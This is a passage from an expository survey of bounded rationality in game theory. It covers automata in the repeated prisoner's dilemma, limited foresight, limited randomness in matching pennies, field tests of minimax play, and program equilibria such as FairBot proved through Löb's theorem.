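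It is also unclear how a population would reach such an equilibrium. Nachbar, in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Strategies that exploited cooperation eventually displaced it, although partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first. He argues that cooperation did well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournament because the available strategies were restricted.

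### When every state has a price

Neyman's players have a limit on memory but no reason to use less than the limit allows. In Rubinstein (1986), *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game never ends and players may use as many states as they like. They care first about their average payoff, and when two strategies give the same payoff, they prefer the one with fewer states.

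Without that cost, players in the endless game can sustain in equilibrium almost any pattern that gives each of them more than constant defection would, by threatening to defect forever if the other departs from it. The cost removes many of these equilibria because a player does better by dropping a threat it never carries out. If two players use grim machines, for example, neither machine ever reaches the state in which it punishes. One player can therefore save the cost of that state by switching to a machine that always cooperates, but then the other can defect in every round unpunished.

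In Rubinstein's later account, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the partner gets 0. If players can drop a state once they no longer need it, steady mutual cooperation is impossible in equilibrium. They either both defect forever or take turns defecting while the other cooperates. Taking equal turns gives each an average of 2 instead of 3. Alternation survives because the threat that supports it needs no extra state. A player whose turn it is to defect keeps defecting until the other cooperates. Rubinstein compares the loss of unused threats to the way institutions and human abilities decay without regular use.

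Later work with Dilip Abreu restores full cooperation by requiring players to choose their machines once, at the start. Each can then use a two-state machine that begins by defecting and starts cooperating only after the partner has also defected. If the partner defects later, the machine returns to its first state as punishment. Both players defect in round 1 and cooperate from then on. Neither can drop the punishing state, because a player who skipped the opening defection would never get any cooperation.

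A limit on the number of states can therefore make cooperation possible, while a penalty for each state can rule it out. The comparison is not exact, because Neyman's game ends and Rubinstein's does not, but other work confirms that the details matter. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) puts a positive but arbitrarily small penalty on memory and lets players choose their machines at random. This restores the full range of payoffs in which each player gets more than the other could hold them down to with a fixed action. In the paper's construction, some states serve two purposes, and an opponent who identified them could exploit the machine. Without the penalty, the opponent would build a huge machine to search for these states, but the penalty makes the search not worthwhile.

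Simulations also show that cooperation can depend on how complexity is penalized. In *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information*, a population of machines that often defect evolves towards cooperation. Cooperation breaks down if the simulation penalizes larger machines, but not if the penalty depends on how often a machine switches between states. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) pairs a finite automaton with a perceptron, a simple model of a neuron that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Each can carry out some strategies that the other can't, so neither measure of complexity is stricter than the other. Cooperation in almost every round can still be an equilibrium if the complexity of the two machines meets certain conditions.

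Nobody has shown that counting states captures what people find difficult. Rubinstein calls his measure naive because it leaves out how complicated the rules for moving between states are. It also doesn't count the effort of finding a good strategy.

### Seeing only a few rounds ahead

People may instead fail at backward induction because they don't look far enough ahead. In Jehiel (2001), *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation*, players in an endless game forecast only a fixed number of coming rounds. Their forecasts for those rounds are correct, and how they feel about later rounds varies at random. Permanent defection is always an equilibrium in an ordinary endless prisoner's dilemma, but according to Heller's summary, Jehiel shows that players with limited foresight cooperate in every equilibrium after the first few rounds. The paper's own summary makes the weaker claim that limited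 foresight may sometimes have this effect.

Players may also cooperate because they misunderstand their partners. Jehiel (2023) considers players who learn from an incomplete record of past play and group many situations into a few classes. They estimate how often others cooperate in each class, without noticing the differences within it. Their resulting beliefs are wrong but can make cooperation look worthwhile.

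These models take the limits as given. Heller asks why those limits would last, since a player who sees one step further than everyone else can defect one round earlier. In Heller's model, the game has an uncertain but probably large number of rounds, and players differ in how early they learn that it is about to end. One-step players find out with one round left, and three-step players with three. Each player also has a probability *p* of discovering the other's foresight before the game starts.

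Heller finds a stable population that contains only one-step and three-step players. All players cooperate as long as they cannot foresee the end of the game. One-step players defect only in the last round. Three-step players defect in the last two rounds, or in the last three if they know they are facing another three-step player.

An example shows why neither type drives out the other. Each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the partner gets 0. The table gives each type's expected total over the last three rounds when *p* is 0.6, with nothing deducted for foresight.

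| | Against a one-step player | Against a three-step player |
|---|---|---|
| **One-step player** | 9 | 5 |
| **Three-step player** | 10 | 4.2 |

A player does better against a one-step player by seeing three steps ahead and defecting first, but does better against a three-step player by seeing only one step ahead. This is because two three-step players often recognise each other and stop cooperating a round sooner, while a three-step player who recognises a one-step partner knows that the partner won't defect until the last round, and so cooperates for longer. Both types do equally well when about 56 per cent of the population are three-step players.

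A two-step player would fare worse than either. Three-step players who recognised a two-step player would defect early, and the two-step player could not see far enough ahead to defect early too. Looking four or more steps ahead brings no advantage, because a player who does so should still wait until three rounds remain before defecting, in the hope that the opponent has not recognised them.

This balance depends on how visible foresight is. With the payoffs in the example, *p* must lie between about 0.44 and 0.75. If it is lower, others notice short-sightedness too rarely for it to be an advantage. If it is higher, players detect each other's foresight so often that they get drawn into defecting earlier and earlier. The balance also depends on how valuable cooperation is. Suppose foresight is free, a lone defector gets one unit more than from mutual cooperation, and the exploited partner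 gets nothing. Heller's condition can then hold only if the payoff from mutual cooperation is more than about 3.15 times the payoff from mutual defection. The payoffs in the ten-round game, 2 and 1, fall short of that ratio.

Heller also finds many other stable populations, including one in which everyone is short-sighted and always defects. The mixture of one-step and three-step players is the only stable population in which players cooperate early on, provided the payoff from mutual cooperation is more than three times the payoff from mutual defection.

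### Cooperating without looking

A person may also gain trust by letting others see that they haven't worked out how much they would gain by defecting. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) models this with a game in which the temptation to defect varies from round to round. One player can look at the size of the temptation before deciding whether to cooperate. The partner sees whether this player looked and whether they cooperated, then decides whether to continue the relationship.

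Suppose, with invented numbers, that cooperating gives the first player 2 per round. Defecting gives 3 with probability 0.9 and 30 with probability 0.1, and it ends the relationship. If the players cooperate, there is a 90 per cent chance of another round, so a lasting relationship is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 to the first player. If the first player checks the temptation before choosing, they will cooperate when it is 3 but defect when it is 30. If they don't check, defecting would give them 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.7 on average, which is less than 20, so they always cooperate.

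Suppose the partner gains 1 from each act of cooperation and loses 20 from a defection. A player who looks is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 per round to the partner, who does better to leave. A player who doesn't look is worth 1 per round. If the partner leaves anyone who looks, the first player can expect 20 from not looking and at most 5.7 from looking. Not looking helps the first player because it removes the occasions on which they would betray the partner.

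The partner must be able to see whether the player looks. With these numbers, a player who could look in secret would expect to get about 25.3 by cooperating until the large temptation appeared, compared with 20 from not looking. If players could always look in secret, appearing not to look would no longer be a reason to trust them.

Jordan and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea in two experiments with money at stake. In the first, participants decided whether to help someone at a cost to themselves, and could check the exact cost first. A second participant then decided how much money to entrust to them. In one version, the second participant could see whether the first had checked the cost, while in the other they could see only whether the first had helped. The second experiment used how long people took to decide as the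 sign of calculation.

In both experiments, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Participants trusted uncalculating helpers more than helpers who had weighed the cost, and the uncalculating helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

If people skipped the calculation only to save effort, it should not have mattered who was watching. The result therefore supports the view that people use uncalculating help to earn trust. It is weaker evidence that limited ability helps, because the participants were able to examine the cost but chose not to. They needed a way to let others see that they were not using that ability.

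### Shallow optimists in the centipede game

The centipede game lets players gain from cooperation in a single long exchange. Two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or to pass. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) studies a six-step version in which the pot starts at 0.5 and doubles at every step. Whoever takes gets 80 per cent of the pot. If nobody takes, the pot reaches 32 and the first player gets 25.6.

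At the final decision, the second player takes 12.8, because passing would bring only 6.4. The first player foresees this and takes one step earlier. The same reasoning applies at every earlier move, so the first player takes 0.4 at the start and leaves 0.1. Players who reason less do much better. The model uses the levels of reasoning described earlier, except that a player who does no reasoning aims for the largest payoff instead of choosing at random. If two players who each reason one step make no mistakes, the game ends with a pot of 8, split into 6.4 and 1.6, and even the smaller share is four times the 0.4 that the first player gets by taking at once.

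Saponara and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players who tended to copy more successful strategies. Some players did no reasoning, and some always took as early as possible. The rest reasoned between one and five steps, with a probability ε of departing from the best response at each step. Some reasoners' errors were equally likely to go in any direction, while others' always led towards taking earlier or always towards taking later. The researchers call a tendency to take later a positive bias, because it amounts to expecting the exchange to last longer.

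Fitting the model to an experiment at Japanese universities gave a realistic noise level (ε) of about 0.19. At that level, about half the population used one step of positively biased reasoning. When players copied success more reliably, the whole population adopted this strategy. The strategy of taking as early as possible never spread. In a separate analysis of an infinitely large population with only the three most common strategies, 60 per cent ended up using one step of positively biased reasoning and 40 per cent did no reasoning.

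Deep reasoning disappeared even though it carried no direct penalty. Each additional step of reasoning built on the errors of the previous ones, so deeper reasoners made less reliable predictions. Longer games favoured optimists more strongly, because passing could lead to a much larger pot. The direction of the bias hardly mattered in games with four steps, but in games with eight, biased optimists were in the majority for ε between 0.05 and 0.2.

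The fitted noise level is very uncertain. Data from an earlier American experiment gave a value of only about 0.06. With that value, optimism was still the most common bias when players copied success reliably, but most players reasoned two steps instead of one. At the fitted strength of copying, one-step optimism was the most common strategy, but only about 18 per cent of the population used it.

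The model's assumptions also favour late taking. All the reasoners start by believing that an unreasoning opponent will hold out for the largest payoff, and they cannot revise their beliefs after seeing how others play. The strategy that represents full rationality is just as rigid, since it takes at the first opportunity even in a population where almost everyone passes. Its failure shows that backward induction works badly against people who don't use it. The simulations did not include a player who could predict the population accurately, and who would therefore pass for several steps and then take just before the others did.

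## The case that in pure competition limits and predictability are liabilities

Limited reasoning can help in chicken and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because both players want to avoid a crash or mutual defection. In constant-sum games, including zero-sum games, the two payoffs always add up to the same total, so the players share no such interest and neither argument works. In these games, extra ability cannot hurt the player who gains it, and a player whose moves an opponent can foresee will lose.

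### Why an improvement cannot hurt

Seeman proves that if a change to a two-player constant-sum game raises player 1's payoff or leaves it the same for every combination of actions, player 1's equilibrium payoff cannot fall. A smaller penalty for computing is one such change.

1. By the minimax theorem, player 1 has a strategy in the original game that guarantees an average of at least *v* against any opponent, and every equilibrium pays player 1 exactly *v*.
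2. After the improvement, the same strategy still guarantees at least *v*, because none of player 1's payoffs has gone down.
3. In any equilibrium of the new game, player 1 is playing a best response, which pays at least as much as the old strategy would.
4. Player 1 therefore gets at least *v*.

The opponent's payoffs may change at the same time in any way, since the last three steps never use them.

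Only the first step needs the game to be constant-sum. In the earlier example of a harmful subsidy, the payoff player 1 could guarantee rose from −1 to 0, but player 1's equilibrium payoff fell from 3 to 0. Before the subsidy, player 1 was getting 4 more than the guarantee because the action that suited player 2 also suited player 1. In a constant-sum game, no player gets more than their guarantee in equilibrium, so there is no such surplus to lose.

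Computing costs stop the game from being constant-sum, because the effort one player expends is not a gain for the other. Seeman shows that the result still holds if only one player's costs depend on the action chosen. Suppose this player transfers the cost to the opponent instead of losing it. The opponent cannot influence the amount transferred and so has no reason to play differently, but the game is now constant-sum and the first proof applies.

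Suppose that showing tails in matching pennies costs player 1 an amount *c*, between 0 and 2. In equilibrium, player 2 shows heads with probability 1/2 − *c*/4, and player 1 averages −*c*/2 per round. With *c* = 1, player 2 shows heads a quarter of the time and player 1 loses half a penny per round on average, whereas without the cost player 1 would break even.

If both players have such costs, an improvement can again do harm. In Seeman's example, the rewards always add up to 6, but player 1 incurs a cost of 1.5 for playing Up and player 2 incurs a cost of 3.5 for playing Right. The table shows each player's reward minus these costs.

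| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Down** | 4, 2 | 1, 1.5 |

In the only equilibrium, each player picks each action half the time, and the average payoffs are 2.5 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. If player 1 no longer incurs a penalty for playing Up, Up is better than Down whatever player 2 does. Player 2 then plays Right, and the payoffs fall to 2 and 0.5. The rewards are still purely competitive, but the two players now have a common interest in avoiding penalized actions, which is enough to make the theorem fail.

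### The harm comes from being known to be strong

Neyman showed that even outside pure competition, extra information cannot hurt a player if the others don't know the player has it. Gossner's equivalence between knowledge and ability suggests that the same is true of extra reasoning power.

The subsidy game shows what happens between complete secrecy and full publicity. Suppose player 2 thinks there is a probability *r* that player 1 has received the subsidy. Player 1 plays Up with the subsidy and Down without it. Left gives player 2 a payoff of 1 either way, while Right gives 2 against Up and −1 against Down. So Right is better for player 2 when 2*r* − (1 − *r*) > 1, or *r* > 2/3.

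| Player 2's belief | Player 1 with the subsidy | Player 1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| *r* below 2/3 | 4 | 3 |
| *r* above 2/3 | 0 | −1 |

Whatever the opponent believes, having the subsidy raises player 1's payoff by 1. Being thought to have it lowers that payoff by 4, whether or not player 1 has it. A weak player who is thought to be strong therefore does worst. This explains why the moderate students in Seeman's school hide their ability but don't try to get rid of it.

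In pure competition a player may also prefer to improve in secret, but an improvement the opponent knows about never leaves the player worse off than before. In the version of matching pennies where tails costs player 1 a penny, player 2 shows tails three-quarters of the time and player 1 averages −0.5. If the cost disappears and player 2 doesn't know, player 2 keeps playing the same way, and player 1 can average +0.5 by showing tails in every round. If player 2 does know, player 1 averages 0, which is still better than −0.5.

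### How much stronger a machine has to be

A player using a simple machine cannot force concessions from an unlimited opponent in a repeated zero-sum game, because the opponent gains nothing by giving in. Gilboa and Samet show that the opponent can hold the machine's long-run average payoff down to what its owner could have guaranteed without it, however many states the machine has. In matching pennies, a machine that does not randomize can guarantee nothing better than losing every round.

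A rough count shows how quickly a ten-state machine starts to lose. For each state, its designer chooses whether to show heads or tails, and which state comes next after each of the opponent's two actions. That gives 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 options per state and 200¹⁰, or about 10²³, possible machines. The opponent can list all the machines that fit the play so far and predict whatever most of them would do next. Each wrong prediction removes at least half of the list, so the opponent makes at most 76 wrong predictions and wins at least 924 rounds out of a thousand.

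Nobody could work through a list of that length. But Fortnow and Whang give a method for matching pennies in which both the computation and the number of rounds grow only polynomially with the number of states, meaning no faster than some fixed power of it. The same task can take exponentially many rounds in the prisoner's dilemma, because there a machine can reward or punish its opponent for earlier moves. A machine can't do this in matching pennies, because a player who predicts its move correctly wins a penny whether it shows heads or tails.

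These results set a limited machine against an opponent with unlimited memory. An opponent whose memory is much larger but still limited may gain almost nothing. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) shows this for zero-sum games between two automata. As both automata grow, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round, even if one automaton's size is a polynomial of the other's, such as its square or cube.

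The smaller player can protect itself by picking its machine at random. Suppose a machine with 1,000 states repeats a randomly chosen sequence of 1,000 moves, each with two options. A rival with a billion states, the cube of 1,000 and about 2³⁰, can remember only some 30 of those moves. Remembering them all would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. A stronger reasoner of this kind therefore needs exponentially more states to profit from its advantage, provided the weaker one has a source of randomness.

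### What it costs to lean towards heads

In matching pennies, a player who chooses heads or tails with equal probability breaks even on average, whatever the opponent knows about the player's strategy. If the player shows heads 60 per cent of the time, an opponent who wins when the coins match can always show heads, winning on average 60 rounds in a hundred and losing 40, for a profit of 20 pennies. In general, a player who shows one side with probability *p* above 1/2 loses an average of 2*p* − 1 pennies per round to an opponent who notices. A hundred rounds are usually enough to raise suspicion, since a fair coin tossed a hundred times lands heads 60 times or more only about 3 per cent of the time.

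An opponent who exploits the first player's lean by showing heads in every round takes a risk, because the first player could notice the pattern, switch to tails and win every time. An opponent who keeps mixing evenly avoids this risk but gains nothing from the lean. Mixing evenly is a purely defensive strategy that earns an average of zero against beginners and experts alike.

A player can choose moves in the right proportions and still be predictable. One who strictly alternates between heads and tails shows each side half the time, but an opponent who spots the pattern wins every round from then on.

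### Running short of randomness

Mixing evenly for *n* rounds takes *n* tosses of a fair coin. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) show in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that if a player has only (1 − γ)*n* tosses, an opponent with unlimited computing power can win at least γ pennies per round on average. A player with 80 tosses for 100 rounds can therefore expect to lose at least 20 pennies to such an opponent.

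The proof uses the same majority prediction as the count of machines above. Before each round, the opponent considers all the sequences of tosses that fit the play so far. Suppose a share *p* of them lead to the more common action. By betting on that action, the opponent gains 2*p* − 1 on average. The opponent also learns something about the tosses, and the average amount in bits is the entropy

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

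One bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. For every *p* from 1/2 to 1, the sum of 2*p* − 1 and *H*(*p*) is at least 1, so the opponent gains at least 1 per round in winnings and information combined, and at least *n* over the whole game. The opponent can learn at most the (1 − γ)*n* bits present at the start, so at least γ*n* must be winnings.

If either player is short of tosses, the game has no exact equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each player would get at least as much as the other's shortage allows, and these amounts would add up to more than zero, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. But if both players have (1 − γ)*n* tosses, there is an approximate equilibrium, in which neither could gain more than γ per round by switching strategy.

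A player with limited randomness also has to decide how to spread it across rounds. Neyman and Okada (2000), in *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy*, find the best way to spread it in any repeated zero-sum game. In matching pennies, the player should toss a fair coin in some rounds and play predictably in the rest, even if the opponent knows which rounds are predictable. This does much better than tossing a slightly biased coin in every round.

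| Randomness per round | Loss per round if the player leans equally in every round | Loss per round if some rounds are fair and the rest predictable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| 0.97 bits (60 to 40) | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.72 bits (80 to 20) | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 bits (89 to 11) | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 0 bits | 1 | 1 |

Let *U*(*h*) be the most that a player can guarantee in a single round with a mixed strategy of at most *h* bits. Neyman and Okada's general result is that in a long game, the highest average the player can guarantee with *h* bits per round is the value at *h* of the smallest concave curve that never falls below *U*. In a game of *n* rounds, the player can get within (*v* − *u*)/*n* of this average, where *v* is the value of one round and *u* is what the player could guarantee without any randomness.

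A 60–40 lean, then, wastes most of the protection that its randomness could provide. Gossner and Vieille (2002), in *How to play with a biased coin?*, show that a player can avoid this waste even when a biased coin is their only source of randomness. The player privately sees one toss per round. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, copying it loses 0.20 per round, but in a long game the player can reduce the loss to about 0.03.

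To do this, the player divides the game into blocks and uses the tosses from one block to choose the actions in the next. The player can get fair choices from a biased coin with an old trick of von Neumann's. The player tosses the coin twice, counts heads-then-tails as "heads" and tails-then-heads as "tails", and ignores pairs that match. With a 60/40 coin, the two useful results each have a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the choice is fair. This method yields only 0.24 fair choices per toss, while methods that process long blocks together yield close to 0.97.

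An opponent may also see some of the tosses. Valizadeh and Gohari (2017), in *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*, suppose that each toss leaks with probability α. With a fair coin, the player's loss per round is then α, so if one toss in four leaks, the player loses a quarter of a penny per round. The loss is the same whether or not the player knows which tosses leaked, because the player can make each action depend on many tosses. For example, if an action depends on whether the number of heads among several fair tosses is odd or even, an opponent who misses even one of them learns nothing about the action.

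*Strategic entropy and complexity in repeated games* (Neyman and Okada, 1999) proves that if a player's total randomness grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the payoff they can guarantee eventually falls to what they could secure with no randomness. In matching pennies, this means losing almost every round. Neyman and Okada apply the result to a player who picks an automaton at random and faces an unlimited opponent. A random choice among ten-state automata supplies at most about 76 bits of randomness, which is very little for a game of a million rounds. In general, choosing at random among *m*-state automata offers no lasting protection if *m* log *m* is small compared with the number of rounds.

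### When computing can replace chance

Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, show that the need for fresh randomness extends to every two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria require mixed strategies. If each player needs at least β random bits to play one round in equilibrium, each needs at least β*n* random bits to play *n* rounds.

Players who can gain from each other sometimes need far less randomness. In one of Hubáček and colleagues' examples, players can cooperate for 3 each, play matching pennies, or punish each other. A player who defects from cooperation gains 3, but the other player then punishes in every remaining round. Both cooperate until the last round and toss a coin only then, so each needs a single random bit however long the game lasts. The threat of punishment replaces most of the randomness they would need in a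 zero-sum game, where there is no cooperation to withdraw.

All these results allow the opponent unlimited computing power. Against an opponent with realistic limits, a player may be able to stretch a few random bits, called a seed, into a long sequence that only looks random. A program that does this is called a pseudorandom generator. Suppose a player uses a 256-bit seed for a million rounds. An unlimited opponent could consider all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, rule out those that don't fit the player's earlier moves, and win almost every round. If the generator is good enough, an opponent with an ordinary computer would do hardly better than guessing.

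Such generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, since reversing it means factoring the product. Budinich and Fortnow prove that if the players' computing time is limited to a polynomial in the number of rounds, *n*, they can come very close to equilibrium with few random bits (any fixed power of *n*, such as √*n*) if and only if one-way functions exist. Most cryptography depends on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist.

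Hubáček and colleagues show that if one-way functions did not exist, an efficient opponent could predict a player who used too little randomness by learning enough about the player's seed. This holds in any repeated zero-sum game where no single action is always at least as good as the others. The advantage they prove is small, roughly a fixed gain in one round of the whole game. They leave open whether an efficient opponent could profit in every round, as an opponent with unlimited computing power can.

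In pure competition, computing power therefore helps a player both to predict and to avoid being predicted. Budinich and Fortnow show, under somewhat stronger assumptions, that a player with very few random bits can hold out against an opponent whose computing time has a fixed limit, as long as the player can compute for longer. But an opponent with a quantum computer like the one in the factoring game could predict a player whose pseudorandom generator relied on factoring being hard.

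### How well people mix

People don't usually carry coins or pseudorandom generators into a contest, and they are poor at producing random-looking sequences in their heads. Barry O'Neill tested people in a laboratory game in *Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games* (1987). Twenty-five pairs of students played 105 rounds each. In every round, each player chose an ace, a two, a three or a joker. Player 1 won if both chose the joker or if they chose different non-joker cards. Player 2 won otherwise. In equilibrium, both players choose the joker 40 per cent of the time and each other card 20 per cent of the time, and player 1 wins 40 per cent of rounds.

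The averages came close to this. Player 1 won about 41 per cent of rounds, and the two sides chose the joker about 36 and 43 per cent of the time. But James Brown and Robert Rosenthal looked at the same data player by player in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis* (1990) and found that many players' choices depended on what had happened in earlier rounds, which equilibrium play rules out. The average win rate gives no sign that either side systematically exploited these patterns, so the students may have been as bad at spotting patterns in their opponents' play as at avoiding them in their own.

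Professional athletes have more practice and more at stake. Mark Walker and John Wooders studied serves in ten major tennis matches for *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001). A server who mixes correctly should win the same share of points when serving to the receiver's left as to the right, because otherwise the server could win more points by using the better direction more often. Walker and Wooders separated the serves by match, server and side of the court, which gave 40 comparisons. The win rates differed significantly at the 5 per cent level in only one comparison, while chance alone would produce about two. But the servers changed direction too often for their choices to be random.

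Ignacio Palacios-Huerta's *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003) covers 1,417 penalty kicks in professional football. Right-footed kickers find shooting left more natural, and left-footed kickers find shooting right more natural. The table gives the percentage of kicks that led to a goal.

| | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's natural side | Goalkeeper dives to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker shoots to the natural side** | 69.9 | 92.9 |
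| **Kicker shoots to the other side** | 95.0 | 58.3 |

By these figures, kickers should choose their natural side 61.5 per cent of the time, and they did so in 60.0 per cent of kicks. Goalkeepers should dive to that side 58.0 per cent of the time and did so in 57.7 per cent. A kicker who mixes sides in the right proportion scores about 79.6 per cent of the time, while one who always shot to the natural side would score 69.9 per cent against goalkeepers who knew it. Palacios-Huerta also found no sign that players' choices depended on their earlier ones, perhaps because days or weeks usually pass between penalties.

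Totals can match the theory even when individual players make mistakes, because those mistakes can cancel out, and tests on a few dozen kicks or serves per player would detect only large errors. In *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (2023), Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and John Wooders used nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 tennis matches. Men's win rates matched the theory very closely and women's somewhat less closely, and higher-ranked players were closer to it than lower-ranked ones.

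Researchers disagree about whether this skill carries over to unfamiliar games. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in *Experientia Docet* (2008) that professional footballers played O'Neill's card game almost exactly as the theory predicts. Wooders re-analysed their data in *Does Experience Teach?* (2010) and found that footballers who used a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to use it too rarely in the second, as if they were correcting their totals. By this measure, the students came closer to random play than the professionals did. Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley then tested poker, bridge and football professionals for *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (2010). None of these groups came close to equilibrium play in the laboratory, and the researchers thought the most likely explanation was that the professionals could not transfer a skill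 learned in their own games.

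## The case that cooperation needs players who can be read

A player in a prisoner's dilemma may want to be predictable, even though a fully predictable player would lose every round of matching pennies, because both players gain if each can make their cooperation depend on the other's. Computer programs can do this, since one program can read another's source code.

### Programs that read each other

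In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then acts. The game lasts one round, so nobody can punish a defector later. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise.

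If both players submit this program, each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

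The same method works in every game with finitely many actions. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any payoffs the players could produce with mixed strategies, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could force them down to. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. Suppose both players submit the same program, which has player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate 60 per cent of the time. If the other player submits a different program, it defects. Player 1 averages 1.2 and player 2 averages 2.4, but player 1 would get at most 1 by submitting anything else. Readable programs can therefore support lopsided deals, much as the blackmailing machine did in the repeated game.

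These equilibria are fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two versions of the program defect against each other if they are written in different programming languages, or if one merely contains an extra comment that doesn't affect what it does. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the copy-checking program to work by J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee in the 1980s, and compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones to include.

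### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program might run its partner's program to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each run starts another, and neither program ever finishes. Barasz and colleagues avoid this by having programs search for mathematical proofs about each other. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a partner that defects.

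Less obviously, FairBot cooperates with another FairBot. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so it might seem that both would keep waiting and eventually defect. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Löb's theorem concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Löb showed that if such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. This is surprising because the quoted statement looks harmless whatever P is. But if Peano arithmetic could prove "if 2 + 2 = 5 has a proof, then 2 + 2 = 5", it could also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. A sound system can therefore prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only when it can already prove P.

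Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P itself, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The argument also works when the two programs differ. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. If A is provable, the second program cooperates, and if B is provable, the first does. A proof of "A and B" would therefore make both A and B true, and Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists. So FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or, within limits, use different proof systems.

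FairBot's main weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against programs that always cooperate.

### What the length limit does

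No computer could run the 2014 version of FairBot, because it has to search through infinitely many possible proofs. Critch limits the search to proofs of at most *k* characters, so the program always finishes. If it finds no proof that its partner will cooperate, it defects. With a very small *k*, it defects even against an unconditional cooperator, because the proof is longer than *k* characters.

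Two limited FairBots cooperate if *k* is large enough. Proving this required a new version of Löb's theorem, because the proof that a program with limit *k* cooperates must itself fit within *k* characters, and it has to mention *k*. Large numbers take few digits to write (10¹⁰⁰ has only 101), so as *k* grows, the space available for the proof grows far faster than the space needed to write *k*, and beyond some point the proof fits. Critch extends the result to programs with different code and different limits, provided both limits are large enough and each program cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof.

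Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compare two programs that differ in what they do when their search for a proof fails. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") cooperates, while DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") defects. DUPOC is another name for the limited FairBot.

Against a program that always defects, CUPOD's move depends on its limit on proof length. A limit of 10 characters is too short for even the simple proof that this opponent will defect, so CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

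The results are harder to guess when each program meets a copy of itself. A large CUPOD defects against its copy, while a large DUPOC cooperates. Critch and colleagues put the problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, who discussed it in small groups for about five minutes. Around 95 per cent expected the search to run out before finding a proof, so two DUPOCs would defect. Most reasoned that a proof would have to show that the first program proves that the second proves that the first proves, and so on forever, which no finite proof could do.

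The proof avoids the endless chain by using a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." Anyone who verified the sentence could also verify that the agents cooperate, and that verification causes DUPOCs to cooperate, so the sentence is true. This argument is itself a way of verifying the sentence, so the agents cooperate. Replacing "cooperate" with "defect" gives the result for CUPOD, since a proof of defection causes a CUPOD to defect.

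The table gives the payoff to the owner of each program, using the payoffs from the background section.

| Program | Length limit | Against a program that always defects | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CUPOD** | 10 characters | 0 | 2 |
| **CUPOD** | Very large | 1 | 1 |
| **DUPOC** | 10 characters | 1 | 1 |
| **DUPOC** | Very large | 1 | 2 |

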